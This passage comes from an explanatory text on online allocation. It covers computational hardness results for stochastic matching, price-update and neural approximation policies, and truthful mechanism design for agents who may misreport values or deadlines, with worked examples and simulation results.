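The booking rule itself can also bias forecasts. Airlines forecast demand from past bookings, which leave out the customers they refused. If an airline protects too few seats, it records few full-fare sales, forecasts low full-fare demand and protects even fewer seats next time, a cycle that researchers call spiral-down. In the small case, a myopic operator grants both units before any request worth 10 arrives. If it records only sales, it will estimate the chance of such a request as zero and never keep a unit for one.

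## Proofs about computing time: how hard the best plan is to find

Even with a perfect forecast, an operator still has to work out the best plan. In the small case this took a few lines of arithmetic, because the two units were identical and the plan depended only on how many were left. When every unit is different, like cars on different streets, the same calculation soon becomes too large for any computer. The operator then has to use an approximate plan, and loses the difference between the online optimum and what that plan earns.

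### Counting the states

The value function needs an entry for every state of the system. A flight with 200 identical seats has only 201 states at any moment. If the units are distinct, the state also has to include which ones are left. Each unit is either free or gone, so n units have 2^n states.

For each request, the dynamic programme goes through all these states and compares up to n + 1 options (granting one of the n units or refusing). The table assumes as many requests as units and a computer that makes a billion comparisons per second.

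| Units | States if identical | States if distinct | Time to find the best plan for distinct units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 0.4 seconds |
| 40 | 41 | about 1.1 trillion | 21 days |
| 60 | 61 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 130,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more units in the same time. Reusable units make the table even larger, because the operator must track when each one returns. If each of ten cars can be rented for up to five days, then each car is either free or due back in one to five days. That gives 6^10, or about 60 million, states instead of 1,024.

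These figures are for one method, and a better one might skip most of the table. But several theorems show that no such shortcut is likely to work for every problem.

### What the hardness labels mean

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, if the time grows with the cube of the size, doubling the size multiplies the time by eight. In the table above, going from 20 to 40 units multiplies the time by about four million.

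NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One example is splitting a group of people into two teams so that at least 100 pairs of rivals end up on opposite teams. Finding such a split may be difficult, but checking one only requires counting pairs. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists, although no one has proved that none does.

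A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting solutions, such as the number of ways to split the group. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. PSPACE covers every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, the counting problems, and games against chance that last many moves, so PSPACE-hard is the strongest of the three labels.

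For an operator, each label means that probably no fast program finds the best plan on every instance, though one may exist for the instances the operator faces. The labels imply that the worst-case running time probably grows faster than any fixed power of the instance size, but not that it must double with each extra unit.

### Requests in a known order

*Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching* (Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues, 2021) considers a taxi company that knows the order in which passengers may appear, each passenger's probability of appearing, and the value of each pairing of passenger and car. When a passenger appears, the company must immediately assign a free car or turn the passenger away.

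They proved that it is PSPACE-hard even to come within some constant factor of the online optimum, including when no value is extremely large and no probability extremely small. The proof starts from a game in which a player's choices and coin flips alternately set switches, and the player wants to satisfy as many conditions on the switches as possible. In the taxi version, assigning an early passenger sets a switch, and the company can serve a later passenger only if the earlier settings satisfy a condition. A company that could plan its assignments well could therefore play the game well. The constant in the proof is close to 1, so the theorem rules out fast policies that always come extremely close to the online optimum, but it does not rule out one that always earns, say, 90% of it.

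They also gave a fast policy that always earns at least 51% of the online optimum. It starts from a linear programme with one variable for each car and passenger, the probability that the plan pairs them. With 40 cars and 40 passengers, this takes 1,600 variables instead of a trillion states.

The linear programme includes a limit that applies only to operators who can't see the future. Such an operator makes its earlier decisions without knowing whether a passenger will appear, so the passenger's appearance is independent of whether a given car is still free. The probability of pairing them is therefore at most the probability that the passenger appears times the probability that the car is still free.

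In the earlier example, a car has a sure request worth 10 now and a 1% chance of one worth 1,000 later. Without the new limit, the linear programme can grant the first request with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01, for a value of 9.9 + 10 = 19.9, which is the hindsight optimum. With the new limit, if it grants the first request with probability x, it can grant the second with probability at most 0.01 × (1 − x). The value is then 10x + 10(1 − x) = 10 for every x, which is the online optimum. With the new limit, the linear programme's value always equals the online optimum for a single unit and is an upper bound on it for several units.

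The company can't just follow these probabilities, because a planned car may already be gone. When a passenger appears, the policy draws a car at random in proportion to the planned probabilities. If the car is free, the policy assigns it with a probability chosen so that each pairing happens about half as often as planned. That alone would earn half the value of the linear programme. If the first draw doesn't lead to an assignment, the policy draws a second time, which raises the share to 0.51. The second draw is useful because the new limit allows only a small probability for a car that the plan has probably used already, so the policy rarely draws such a car twice.

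An improvement of 0.01 matters because, by the prophet inequality, no policy can guarantee more than half of the hindsight optimum in this problem. Stronger guarantees are therefore possible relative to the online optimum. Ideas from a follow-up paper raised the share to 0.526, and later papers reached 0.632 and 0.652. Braverman, Derakhshan and colleagues (2024) proved the best figure for this problem, 0.678, in *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling*. They call the operator with unlimited computing a "philosopher", by analogy with the prophet.

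The policy behind the 0.632 guarantee nominates each free car independently, with a probability taken from the plan, and gives the passenger the best nominated car. With 100 free cars, each with probability 1/100, it nominates no car about 37% of the time and sometimes nominates several. Braverman and colleagues link the draws so that the policy nominates exactly one. Their method takes two cars at a time and randomly shifts probability from one to the other until one of them has probability 0 or 1, while keeping their sum and each car's average probability the same.

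Some loss remains because the operator can't control which cars are still free. Suppose the free cars' probabilities add up to 0.5 on half of all days and 1.5 on the other half. Under the plan, the passenger is served every time, but the policy serves the passenger half the time on the first kind of day and always on the second, or 75% of the time overall.

Braverman and colleagues guarantee 0.685 when each car is worth the same to every passenger who can use it and each passenger either appears or doesn't. They also proved that approximating the best plan within some constant factor remains PSPACE-hard even when all pairings are worth the same. *The Keychain Problem* (2025) allows any correlation among the values and guarantees 0.632, with a running time that grows with the number of possible scenarios.

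### Requests drawn from one distribution

These hardness proofs need a fixed order, so that the passengers who set the switches come before those who test them. When every request is drawn independently from the same distribution, the order can't be fixed, and whether this makes the problem easier was an open question for years. Teng and Yang (2026) proved in *Computational Hardness of Online Stochastic Matching* that it doesn't. They found the main proofs in extensive exchanges with two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

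Coming within some constant factor of the online optimum is NP-hard even if all requests are worth the same and each can use only two units. In this case the operator should grant every request it can, so it only has to choose which of the two units to give.

Their proof starts from the maximum-cut problem. Each point in a network is marked plus or minus, and the cut is the number of lines joining points with different marks. It is NP-hard to come within some constant factor of the largest cut, even if every point has exactly three lines.

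For a single line between points u and v, the construction has four units, u+, u−, v+ and v−. There are four types of request:

- A common request for u can use u+ or u−.
- A common request for v can use v+ or v−.
- A rare plus request can use u+ or v+.
- A rare minus request can use u− or v−.

Suppose one common request for each point has arrived, so that one unit of each pair is left. If u+ and v− are left, the operator can serve a rare request of either type. If u+ and v+ are left, it can serve a plus request but must refuse a minus request. So the operator does better leaving different signs at the two ends of the line.

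In a larger network, the operator wants different signs at the ends of as many lines as possible, which is the maximum-cut problem. For a simple example, suppose the network is a triangle and one common request arrives for each point first. Each line then brings a rare request with probability 1%, equally likely to be plus or minus. A line adds 0.01 to expected welfare if its ends differ and 0.005 if they match. At most two of the three lines can have different ends, so the best plan earns 3 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 3.025, ignoring the tiny chance that two rare requests compete for a unit. Anyone who could compute this total could work out that the largest cut is 2.

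With independent draws, a rare request can arrive at any time, and the signs matter only if each end of its line has had exactly one common request so far. The operator can therefore adapt the signs to the requests it has seen. In the triangle, if only two of the points have had a request, it can give them different signs, so it may do better than any fixed cut. Teng and Yang remove this advantage by replacing each point with many copies. About the same fraction of every point's copies has then had exactly one common request, so adapting gains almost nothing.

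### One unit, requests in random order

An operator with a single unit can find the best plan quickly if it knows the order of the requests or if all requests come from one distribution, because it only needs one number for each position in the sequence. Teng and Yang proved that finding the best policy becomes #P-hard if the requests have different known distributions and arrive in random order. The value of waiting then depends on which requests are still to come, and n requests have 2^n possible subsets.

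In the construction, most requests are worth 1 with a small probability and otherwise nothing, while one request is worth a sure amount x. The decision is easy when the sure request arrives, because the operator only has to compare x with the probability that at least one remaining request is worth 1. If the remaining requests have chances of 1%, 2% and 3%, that probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.059, so the operator accepts any x above 0.059.

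The difficulty comes from another sure request, worth q. If it arrives first, the operator has to compare q with the expected welfare of continuing, which is an average over every set of requests that might remain when x arrives. Teng and Yang show that computing this average exactly for a few values of x would make it possible to count how many subsets of a list of numbers add up to a given target, which is a #P-hard problem.

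In practice the result hardly affects the operator. They cite a 2023 paper by Dütting and co-authors that gives a method for coming as close to the online optimum as the operator likes. For any chosen degree of closeness, the computing time grows as a fixed power of the number of requests.

### How much welfare the hard part is worth

A hardness proof needs only some hard instances, and the welfare at stake in them can be small. In Teng and Yang's construction, the common requests alone bring in about 0.896 per point for any operator who grants whatever it can. For the proof to work, the rare requests have to be so rare that they add less than 0.01 per point. An operator who ignored the signs would therefore still earn more than 99% of the online optimum. A fast policy can guarantee 67.8% of the online optimum for requests in a known order, and nobody knows where between these two levels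 the best guarantee for a fast policy lies.

Measuring against the hindsight optimum makes it possible to compare the loss from not knowing future requests with the loss from limited computing. When all requests are worth the same and come from one known distribution, no operator without foresight can guarantee more than about 82.1% of the hindsight optimum. *Optimal Online Stochastic Matching* (2026) gives a policy that reaches this limit when there are many requests, but according to Teng and Yang it takes exponential time. The best guarantee they list for a fast policy is 71.6%. On the worst instances, an operator therefore loses about 18% of the hindsight optimum by not knowing future requests, and at most another 10.5% because of limited computing.

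All these constructions have only one copy of each unit. With many copies, rules that need little computation come close to the best plan, as the fixed plan did in the hiring problem. Re-solving the linear programme does better still. Li and Zhang cite a method by Bumpensanti and Wang that keeps regret bounded while the number of times it solves the programme grows only as log log T, where T is the number of requests. For a million requests, log log T is about 3.

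### One price update per request

Some methods never solve a linear programme. Lyu's method, which keeps a price for each resource, grants a request if its value is at least the total price of the resources it would use. With a single resource and one unit per request, the update after each request is

new price = old price − step × (units left ÷ requests left − units used),

where "units used" is 1 if the request's value reaches the price and 0 otherwise. The ratio is the number of units the operator can afford to spend per request. Spending more than that raises the price, and spending less lowers it.

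Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 50 units are left for 100 requests, and the price is 0.5, so the operator grants half of all requests on average. It refuses the next request. There are now 50 units for 99 requests, so it should grant 50.5% of them. With a step of 2/99, the price falls to 0.490 and the operator grants 51.0%, which starts to use up the surplus. With a step of 0.002, the price hardly moves and the operator grants 50.1%, which is too few to use all the units.

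The same refusal with 1,000 requests left would change the target by only 0.05 percentage points, so the best step depends on how much time remains. Lyu starts with large steps while the prices are still unknown, shrinks them until halfway through, and then increases them again as the end approaches. In a test with 10,000 requests and ten resources, this method had a regret of 34, compared with 62 without the late increase in the steps and 74 when the price did not depend on the remaining stock.

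With ten resources, each decision took about 50 nanoseconds on a laptop, while re-solving at every request took 3.6 milliseconds. The regret grows with the logarithm of the number of requests, and Lyu proves that in general it can't grow more slowly, even if the operator knows the distribution and has unlimited computing. More computing can therefore reduce the regret by at most a constant factor.

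In a test with 5,000 requests and enough of each resource for half the demand, the price updates had a regret of 38.4 and re-solving had 31.7. Granting half the requests at random would earn about 2,500, and the hindsight optimum is at least that large, so the difference of 6.7 is less than 0.3% of the optimum. The proof assumes that requests are independent draws from one distribution and that values have no gaps near the cutoff. The operator must also supply a cautious estimate of how strongly the number of granted requests responds to the price.

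Prices are less suitable when there are few types of request and many ways to serve each, such as different combinations of warehouses for one order, because several ways may tie at the best prices. Li and Zhang's policy instead stores the fraction of each type's requests that it plans to serve in each way. At each arrival, it shifts the fractions for one type towards ways that earn more and away from those that use resources the plan overuses. It then serves the request in the way with the largest fraction.

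These fractions never have to be exact. Li and Zhang prove that the policy makes no mistake when the forecast is accurate and its plan is within a fixed distance of a best plan, because some best plan then also uses the way with the largest fraction. On average, the plan is further away than that only a bounded number of times, no matter how many requests there are. But the bound can be very large. They cite problems in which every policy's regret grows exponentially with the number of resources, no matter how much computing the policy uses.

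### Neural approximations for large matching systems

When agents on both sides wait to be matched, as on a games or ride-hailing platform, the state is the number of agents waiting in each class. Even if no queue held more than 99 agents, four classes would have 100 million states and 120 classes would have 10^240. *Dynamic control of stochastic matching systems in heavy traffic* (Ata and Xu, 2025) uses a neural network to approximate the value function of such systems.

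The method assumes that many agents arrive and that the two sides are in balance. The queue lengths then behave approximately like a continuous random motion, for which the value function satisfies a known equation. A neural network learns how the value changes when one more agent joins each queue, which gives the opportunity cost of using an agent from that queue. The policy subtracts both agents' opportunity costs from the value of each possible match. It makes matches slightly faster than a long-run plan prescribes when the result is positive, and slightly slower otherwise.

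Ata and Xu compared this policy with five simple rules in simulations. The table gives the shortfall from a perfectly steady flow of matches, in thousands, including the costs of waiting and of agents who give up.

| Classes | First-come-first-served | Greedy | Best simple rule | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| 24 | 69.3 | 55.8 | 31.7 | 20.7 |
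| 120 | 286.8 | 203.8 | 71.8 | 49.2 |

With 120 classes, the neural policy's shortfall is 76% smaller than greedy's. The best simple rule here, greedy restricted to the matches that the long-run plan uses, achieves 85% of that reduction without a neural network. With four classes, the neural policy is only about 5% better than the best simple rule, little more than the margin of error.

The best simple rule also varies from network to network. It was greedy for the 8-class system in the table and fixed priorities for the 24-class one. In another 8-class network, greedy had the largest shortfall of all, nearly three times that of first-come-first-served. An operator who relies on simple rules therefore has to simulate several of them on its own network. The neural policy did best on all nine networks that Ata and Xu tried. They drew many of the waiting costs and departure rates at random,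 so the gains may differ in size on real platforms. Nobody knows how far the neural policy is from the online optimum, since exact planning was infeasible even for four classes.

### When computing is the limit

An operator who can't compute the online optimum can still get an upper limit on it from the linear programme of Papadimitriou and colleagues, provided the requests are independent and come in a known order and each unit can be used only once. Suppose a company's present policy earns 940 an hour in simulation, the linear programme gives 1,000 and the hindsight optimum is 1,150. A better-computed policy could then earn at most 60 an hour more. At least 150 of the gap of 210 between the present policy and the hindsight optimum comes from not knowing the future.

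More computing is likely to help most when an operator has dozens or hundreds of distinct units, few or no duplicates, and requests that can use several of the units, as with taxis spread over a city. With fewer than about 25 units, the full table takes only seconds or minutes to compute. With hundreds of copies of each unit, price updates or occasional re-solving leave little to gain. If the forecast is poor, a more exact plan may earn no more than a rough one.

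The time available to answer each request can also be the limit. At 3.6 milliseconds per request, the laptop in Lyu's test could re-solve for about 275 requests a second. Above that rate, the operator needs more computers, less frequent re-solving or a rule that takes less computation.

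## Agents who can misreport their value or arrival time

The welfare figures so far assume that the operator knows the value of each request. Often only the agent knows it, and the operator has to ask. Suppose the units in the small case are free. An early agent whose request has a value of 4 then benefits from claiming a value of 10, because the operator always grants such requests. If all the early agents do this, the planning operator grants both units at once and achieves a welfare of 8, the same as the myopic operator. The welfare gap of 3 disappears, and the forecast no longer helps. First-come-first-served is unaffected, because it never uses the reported values.

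Operators usually respond by charging for units. Payments don't change welfare directly, but they change what agents have reason to report.

### Delays and invented deadlines

In a single auction, charging the winner the second-highest bid makes honest bidding optimal, but this no longer works when agents can choose which auction to enter. Parkes (2007), in *Online Mechanisms*, describes an ice-cream seller who can make one cone an hour and sells it to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Two buyers are there for both hours and value a cone at 100 and 80. A third comes only for the second hour and values one at 60. If everyone is honest, the first buyer pays 80 in the first hour and the second buyer pays 60 in the second. But if the first buyer stays away for the first hour, the second buyer gets that hour's cone for nothing, and the first buyer pays only 60 in the second hour.

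This delay does not change welfare, because the same two people get cones. But if the third buyer valued a cone at 110, the buyer who waited would get nothing, and total welfare would be 190 instead of 210.

Agents can also pretend to be in a hurry. Stein, Gerding and colleagues (2012), in *A Model-Based Online Mechanism with Pre-Commitment*, describe a charging point that can charge one car an hour. Charging car A is worth 1 to its owner, and the car leaves after the first hour. Charging car B is worth 100, and it can stay for two hours. The operator charges A first, because this leaves time for both. Then car C arrives for the second hour only, with a value of 200, and B gets nothing. If B's owner had claimed to be leaving after one hour, B would have got the first hour for a payment of 1.

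Here the lie would have raised welfare from 201 to 300, because it would have undone a bad decision. Without the third car, the same lie would have made the operator lose the request worth 1. The larger problem is that if every owner claims to be in a hurry, the operator can't tell which cars can wait, which it needs to know to fit them all in.

### The monotonicity condition

An allocation rule is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. When each agent wants one thing, a truthful rule must be monotone, meaning that a winning agent would still win if it reported a higher value, an earlier arrival or a later departure. Parkes bases this result on *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* (Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2005).

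A monotone rule is paired with charging each winner its critical value, the lowest value it could have reported for the same stay and still won. Both ice-cream buyers would pay 60, because either could have bid just over 60 and still got a cone in one of the two hours. The first buyer therefore no longer gains by waiting.

The payment makes honesty optimal for two reasons:

- An agent's reported value decides whether it wins but not what it pays. Exaggerating helps it win only when the price is above its true value, and understating can only lose it a unit that it would have been glad to buy.
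- A shorter stay never lowers the price. If a certain value wins with a short stay, monotonicity means that it also wins with a longer one, so the critical value for the longer stay is no higher.

The condition is also necessary, provided the operator pays nothing to losing agents and no agent can end up worse off by taking part.

The proof assumes that agents can't overstate how long they will stay, which is reasonable for a car that has to be plugged in. If they can, no deterministic truthful rule guarantees any fixed share of the hindsight optimum in the ice-cream problem. A computing centre can get around this by holding back a job's results until the departure time its owner reported.

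In the ice-cream problem, the greedy rule is monotone and guarantees at least half of the hindsight optimum. Another rule guarantees about 62% (1/1.618), but it is not monotone. Parkes proves that no truthful rule without randomisation can guarantee more than half, so the second rule loses its worst-case advantage when agents can lie.

Rules that learn from early arrivals are also easy to manipulate. Suppose an operator with one unit observes two requests without granting either. It then sells to the first agent whose value exceeds both, at a price equal to the higher of the two. The requests are worth 6, 2, 4 and 8, in order of arrival, so the operator sets the price at 6 and sells to the agent with value 8. But if the first agent can stay, it does better by delaying its request until the agents with values 2 and 4 have arrived. The operator then sets the price at 4 and sells to the agent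 with value 6, so welfare falls from 8 to 6.

Parkes repairs the rule by letting the best agent from the learning period buy at the second-best value seen, if it is still present. The first agent now wins by reporting truthfully and pays 2. Welfare in this instance is still 6. With many agents whose values come in random order, the repaired rule still guarantees at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the hindsight optimum, and no rule can guarantee more.

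### An agent who wants several units

Greedy can stop being truthful when agents want more than one unit. Gerding, Robu and colleagues (2011), in *Online Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging*, show this for plug-in hybrids, whose owners gain something from every unit of charge because it replaces fuel. One unit is available in each of two hours, and there are three cars:

| Car | Present | Value of first unit | Value of second unit |
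|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both hours | 10 | 4 |
| B | First hour | 5 | none |
| C | Second hour | 2 | none |

Greedy gives each unit to the car that values it most at that moment, so A gets both. Suppose the other cars' values stay the same but A values each unit at 4. A then loses the first hour to B and gets one unit. If A instead values the units at 10 and 3, it gets two. A therefore gets a second unit when that unit is worth 3 to it, but not when it is worth 4. With several units, monotonicity requires a cutoff for each unit that doesn't depend on the agent's own report, and greedy has no such cutoff for A's second unit.

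No payments can make honest reporting the best choice for every car here. For two units, A must pay at least 5 + 2 = 7, because otherwise a car present for only one of the hours could gain by exaggerating. For one unit, A must pay at most 2, because a car that valued a single unit at just over 2 would win it in the second hour. Honest reporting therefore leaves A with at most 14 − 7 = 7, while hiding the wish for a second unit leaves it with at least 10 − 2 = 8.

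Gerding and colleagues change the allocation instead. For each hour of A's stay, the operator finds the lowest value that would have won a unit without A, which is 5 in the first hour and 2 in the second. It sorts these from low to high, so A's first unit costs 2 and its second costs 5. A values a second unit at only 4, so the operator withholds it. The operator can't give that unit to C either, because C would have to pay 4, A's value for a second unit, and C values the unit at only 2.

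The operator leaves one unit unused even though two cars want it. Welfare is 10, compared with 14 for greedy allocation with honest agents and 15 with hindsight.

The operator can withhold the unit at once, or it can charge the car and take the energy back when the car leaves. The second option usually wastes less, because the price of a second unit may fall before then. If A and C could stay for a third hour, and one more unit became available then, A's second unit would cost only 2 and A would keep it. C would get the third unit, for a total of 16. Withholding at once would waste the second hour's unit and give a total of 14. Taking energy back requires batteries that can discharge quickly, which may not be practical.

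Gerding and colleagues construct cases in which half of all units go to waste, but losses were far smaller in their simulations. They drew arrival times, departure times and driving distances from a British trial with 25 electric cars, and simulated neighbourhoods of 30 and 200 households. Their rule achieved at least 95% of the hindsight optimum or, where that took too long to compute, of the result of a good scheduling heuristic with honest agents. When the operator took energy back on departure, it typically reclaimed 1–2% of the units and always less than 10%. The best fixed price did almost 10% worse in the small neighbourhood and up to 5% worse in the large one.

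### Committing in advance with a forecast

The hybrid mechanism uses no forecast. Stein and colleagues study fully electric cars, which are worth nothing to their owners unless they have enough charge for the next trip. Repeatedly revising the charging plan can therefore waste electricity on cars that never finish charging. It also gives owners a reason to report false deadlines, as in the example of the patient car.

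Their mechanism makes promises, and uses expected demand to decide which promises are safe:

1. The operator draws 20 possible futures from records of past arrivals.
2. It takes the waiting cars one at a time, in order of value per unit of charge, and works out a good schedule for each future with that car included as a candidate.
3. If the car gets its full charge in at least half of the schedules, the operator promises to charge it by its departure time.
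4. The operator decides later when to charge the car, and may interrupt it for a more urgent one as long as it keeps every promise.
5. On departure, the owner pays the lowest value that would still have earned the promise.

A car that can stay longer fits into at least as many schedules as one that must leave sooner, so it gets its promise no later. To stop owners from gaining by timing their arrival, the operator also repeats the vote whenever a car was due to arrive in one of the sampled futures, and keeps the schedule fixed between these times.

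The earlier example shows why an operator needs a forecast before making promises. If the operator doesn't expect the car worth 200, it promises to charge both of the first two cars, has no time left for the third and earns 101. If most of the sampled futures include such a car, the operator makes a promise only to the car worth 100, charges it in the first hour, then charges the car worth 200 and earns 300.

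Stein and colleagues simulated up to 100 cars in a neighbourhood of 50 households, again using data from the British trial. They compared their planner with a greedy rule that favours the cars present with the highest value per unit of charge. The table gives welfare as a share of the hindsight optimum.

| | No promises, honest agents assumed | Promises, honesty is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | about 93% | below 35% in the worst setting |
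| Planner with 20 sampled futures | about 93% | 92–97% |

With honest agents, the forecast adds nothing, because the operator can drop a car whenever a better one arrives. Once the operator has to keep its promises, the greedy rule promises electricity to low-value cars and has none left for owners who urgently need to travel. It does worst when a quarter of the cars have high values, and the planner then earns more than two and a half times as much.

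An operator who tested both rules on honest simulated agents would conclude that the forecast was not worth buying. That conclusion would be wrong once real owners began to report strategically. The test does favour the planner in one respect, because the planner samples futures from the same distributions that generate the simulated cars, so its forecast is never biased.

### Paying for the welfare an agent costs the others

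The mechanisms for charging cars are approximations designed to be truthful. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, start from the exact non-myopic plan and find payments that make truthful reporting optimal. Each agent pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' expected welfare.

Suppose three agents have jobs worth 10, 6 and 4 waiting for one machine. The machine does one job per period, and each period of delay reduces a job's value by 10%. The best plan does them in order of value. Without the first job, the other two would finish one period earlier and be worth 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6. With it, they are worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 4 = 8.64. The first agent therefore pays the difference, 0.96. When its turn comes, the second pays 0.4 for delaying the last job, and the last agent pays nothing. The first agent would have paid 6 in an auction for a single slot,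 where it would have excluded the others, but here it only delays them.

After paying, an agent is left with

its own value + the others' welfare − the others' welfare without it.

The agent's report can't affect the last term. The first two add up to total welfare, which the exact plan maximises if the report is true. A false report can only lead the operator to a plan with lower total welfare, and the agent would bear the whole loss.

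This holds in every period, even if agents learn more about their own values over time, as long as what one agent learns is independent of what the others learn. No agent does better by leaving the scheme, and the operator never has to pay anyone.

The guarantee is weaker than the one from monotonicity, because honesty is optimal only if the others are honest too. Parkes adds that agents must share the operator's forecast. An agent who thinks the forecast is wrong may expect to gain by misreporting to push the operator towards a plan the agent considers better.

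### When the plan is only approximate

The proof requires an exactly optimal plan, which is impractical to compute for most large problems. In the earlier airport example, the true opportunity cost of sending the car was $14.23, but the plan based on average demand estimated it at $20, so the operator refused a passenger offering $19. Suppose the operator uses this quick plan to decide who gets the car but calculates the pivot payment accurately by simulation. If the passenger values the ride at $19 but falsely offers $21, they get the ride, pay $14.23 and gain $4.77. They benefit from lying because the operator would have wrongly refused their truthful offer.

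An approximate plan can also overcharge honest agents. Suppose an operator has a van and a sedan, and three agents make requests at the same time. The first needs the van and values it at 10, the second needs both vehicles and values them at 18, and the third needs the sedan and values it at 7. If the operator picks requests in order of value per vehicle, it serves the first and third agents for a total value of 17, although serving only the second would give 18. Without the first agent, the operator would serve the second. If each agent pays the loss its presence appears to cause the others, the first pays 18 − 7 = 11 for a van it values at 10. It would do better to report a value of 8, because it would then lose and pay nothing.

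Parkes notes that if the plan and the welfare estimates are accurate to within some small amount, no agent can gain more than about that amount by lying, as long as the others are honest.

### Posted prices

The operator can avoid the problem by not asking agents for their values. Instead, it posts a price equal to its estimate of the opportunity cost, and an agent buys if its value is at least that price. A planning operator applies the same test to a request whose value it knows, so with exact opportunity costs, posted prices achieve the online optimum for agents who decide on arrival. In the small case, the operator charges 3 while it has two units and 7 when it has one, so one early agent buys and the next does not, as in the best plan for known values.

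Posted prices remain truthful when the estimate is wrong, because the operator uses the same number for the decision and the payment, and sets it without hearing from the agent. If the airport price is $20, the passenger who values the ride at $19 declines and the operator loses $4.77 in expected welfare, but the passenger has no report to distort.

Several rules from earlier sections work as posted prices. The rule that guarantees half of the hindsight optimum for one unit grants the unit to the first request above a fixed cutoff, so the operator can post the cutoff as the price. Lyu's price updates depend only on whether a request reached the price, which the agent reveals by buying or not. For an agent who wants several units, the operator posts a price for each quantity. In the small case, one unit costs 3 and two cost 10, so an early agent who values each of two units at 4 buys one.

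Agents who can wait may hold out for a lower price. To prevent this, Parkes describes charging each agent the lowest price during its stay. The operator has to calculate these prices as if the agent had never come, so that the agent can't influence them.

Posted prices limit how an operator can charge for flexibility. For example, an operator might want to charge 20 to an agent it can serve in either of two hours and 30 to one who insists on a particular hour. No pair of hourly prices can do this, because if either hour cost 20, an agent who insisted on that hour would pay 20. Price-based rules also differ in how much they rely on forecasts. In simulations of electric-vehicle charging by Hayakawa, Gerding and Stein (2018), a truthful rule based on first-come-first-served did well when the operator could estimate the future cost of electricity reliably or when supply was very tight. A rule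 that responded to events did very well when cost estimates were highly uncertain and supply was less tight.

### When the operator cannot charge

Many operators, such as food charities and public services, can't charge money. For them, the simplest truthful rule is to let each agent choose from whatever is left when it arrives. According to *Online Auctions for Dynamic Assignment* (Gujar and Faltings, 2016), Zou and co-authors proved that this is the only truthful rule without payments when agents can arrive late or leave early. In Gujar and Faltings's simulations, this rule often beat auctions designed for the worst case, which did well only when agents competed strongly for the resources.

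An operator who serves the same agents repeatedly can also reward honesty with future allocations. One common way is to give each agent a fixed budget of virtual currency to bid with, as some operators do when they share out food among food banks. In *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, Blanchard and Jaillet (2026) study an operator who gives out one item per round and knows how likely each value is. They prove that the operator's average loss per round, compared with knowing every agent's true value, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds, and in favourable cases almost as fast as 1/T. For 10,000 rounds, these rates give losses of about 1% and 0.01% of the largest possible value, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

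The loss is smallest when agents often value an item almost equally. The operator can then reward one agent or penalise another by choosing which of them gets the item, with almost no loss of welfare. The slower rate is typical when values come from a short list and agents never tie for an item.

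## Simulations: welfare and running time measured side by side

A proof can bound a policy's loss, but it can't show how much an operator would gain on its own streets or how long each decision would take to compute. Researchers measure both by running several policies on the same simulated requests and timing the computation. How well the results apply to a real system depends on how closely the simulation resembles it.

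Hayakawa and Hato tested first-come-first-served, a myopic optimiser and a non-myopic planner on the same booking problem, and compared each with the hindsight optimum. They assume that travellers report honestly, and suggest adding the payments of the dynamic pivot mechanism to give travellers a reason to do so.

### A town with four stops

Each traveller in this problem books a whole outing. When the traveller is ready to set out, a phone app sends the operator a list of every suitable plan and the reward from each. The traveller takes part only if the operator can promise an outing that meets every deadline, including the one for getting home.

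The town has four stops, A, B, C and D, joined by ten one-way links. A and D are residential and office areas, and B and C are places to go out. Crossing a link takes one time step, except between C and D, where it takes two. The links to and from B carry one traveller per step, and the others carry three. A run lasts eight steps, and B is open only during steps 3, 4 and 5.

| | Commuters | Tourists |
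|---|---|---|
| Journey | A to D, or D to A | From A back to A |
| Time allowed | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| Condition | Must leave at once | At least one step at B while it is open |
| Average value of a step | 250 at the destination | 200 at B, 100 at C, 50 at A or D |

Hayakawa and Hato varied the number of agents from 10 to 40, made 10% or 20% of them tourists, and ran ten random trials for each setting. The quickest route from A to D goes through B, so commuters and tourists compete for the same few places.

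### Moving a traveller who has already booked

First-come-first-served fixes a traveller's plan at booking. The other two operators guarantee only that accepted travellers will meet their deadlines. Before each move, they check that at least one set of plans still achieves this without overloading any link. As long as such a set exists, they can change anyone's route.

Suppose a tourist books at step 0, and the best plan is to leave A at step 2, spend steps 3 and 4 at B and then go home. At step 2, a commuter asks to travel from A to D. The route through B would give the commuter two steps at D, and the route through C only one. Under first-come-first-served, the tourist already holds the only place on the link from A to B at step 2, so the commuter has to go through C.

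A floating booking system has the tourist wait at A for one more step. With average values, the tourist loses a step at B worth 200 and gains a step at A worth 50, while the commuter gains a step at D worth 250. Welfare rises by 100, and the tourist still visits B and gets home on time. The operator needs no forecast for this, because both travellers have booked by step 2.

### Ten sampled futures

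The myopic optimiser records every combination of plans that fulfils its promises. At each step it finds the combination with the highest total reward, makes that combination's moves, and deletes the combinations those moves rule out. With 40 agents and 20% tourists, there were 1.13 × 10^17 feasible combinations, which would take a computer more than three years to check at a billion per second. Hayakawa and Hato therefore store them in a zero-suppressed binary decision diagram, a compressed decision tree that holds any part shared by several plans only once.

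The planner uses the same diagram but also includes the travellers it expects:

1. Before the first step, it adds the possible plans of future travellers to the diagram.
2. At each step, it draws ten sets of values for the travellers still to come.
3. For each possible combination of current moves, it finds the best total reward in each of the ten futures.
4. It makes the moves with the highest average.

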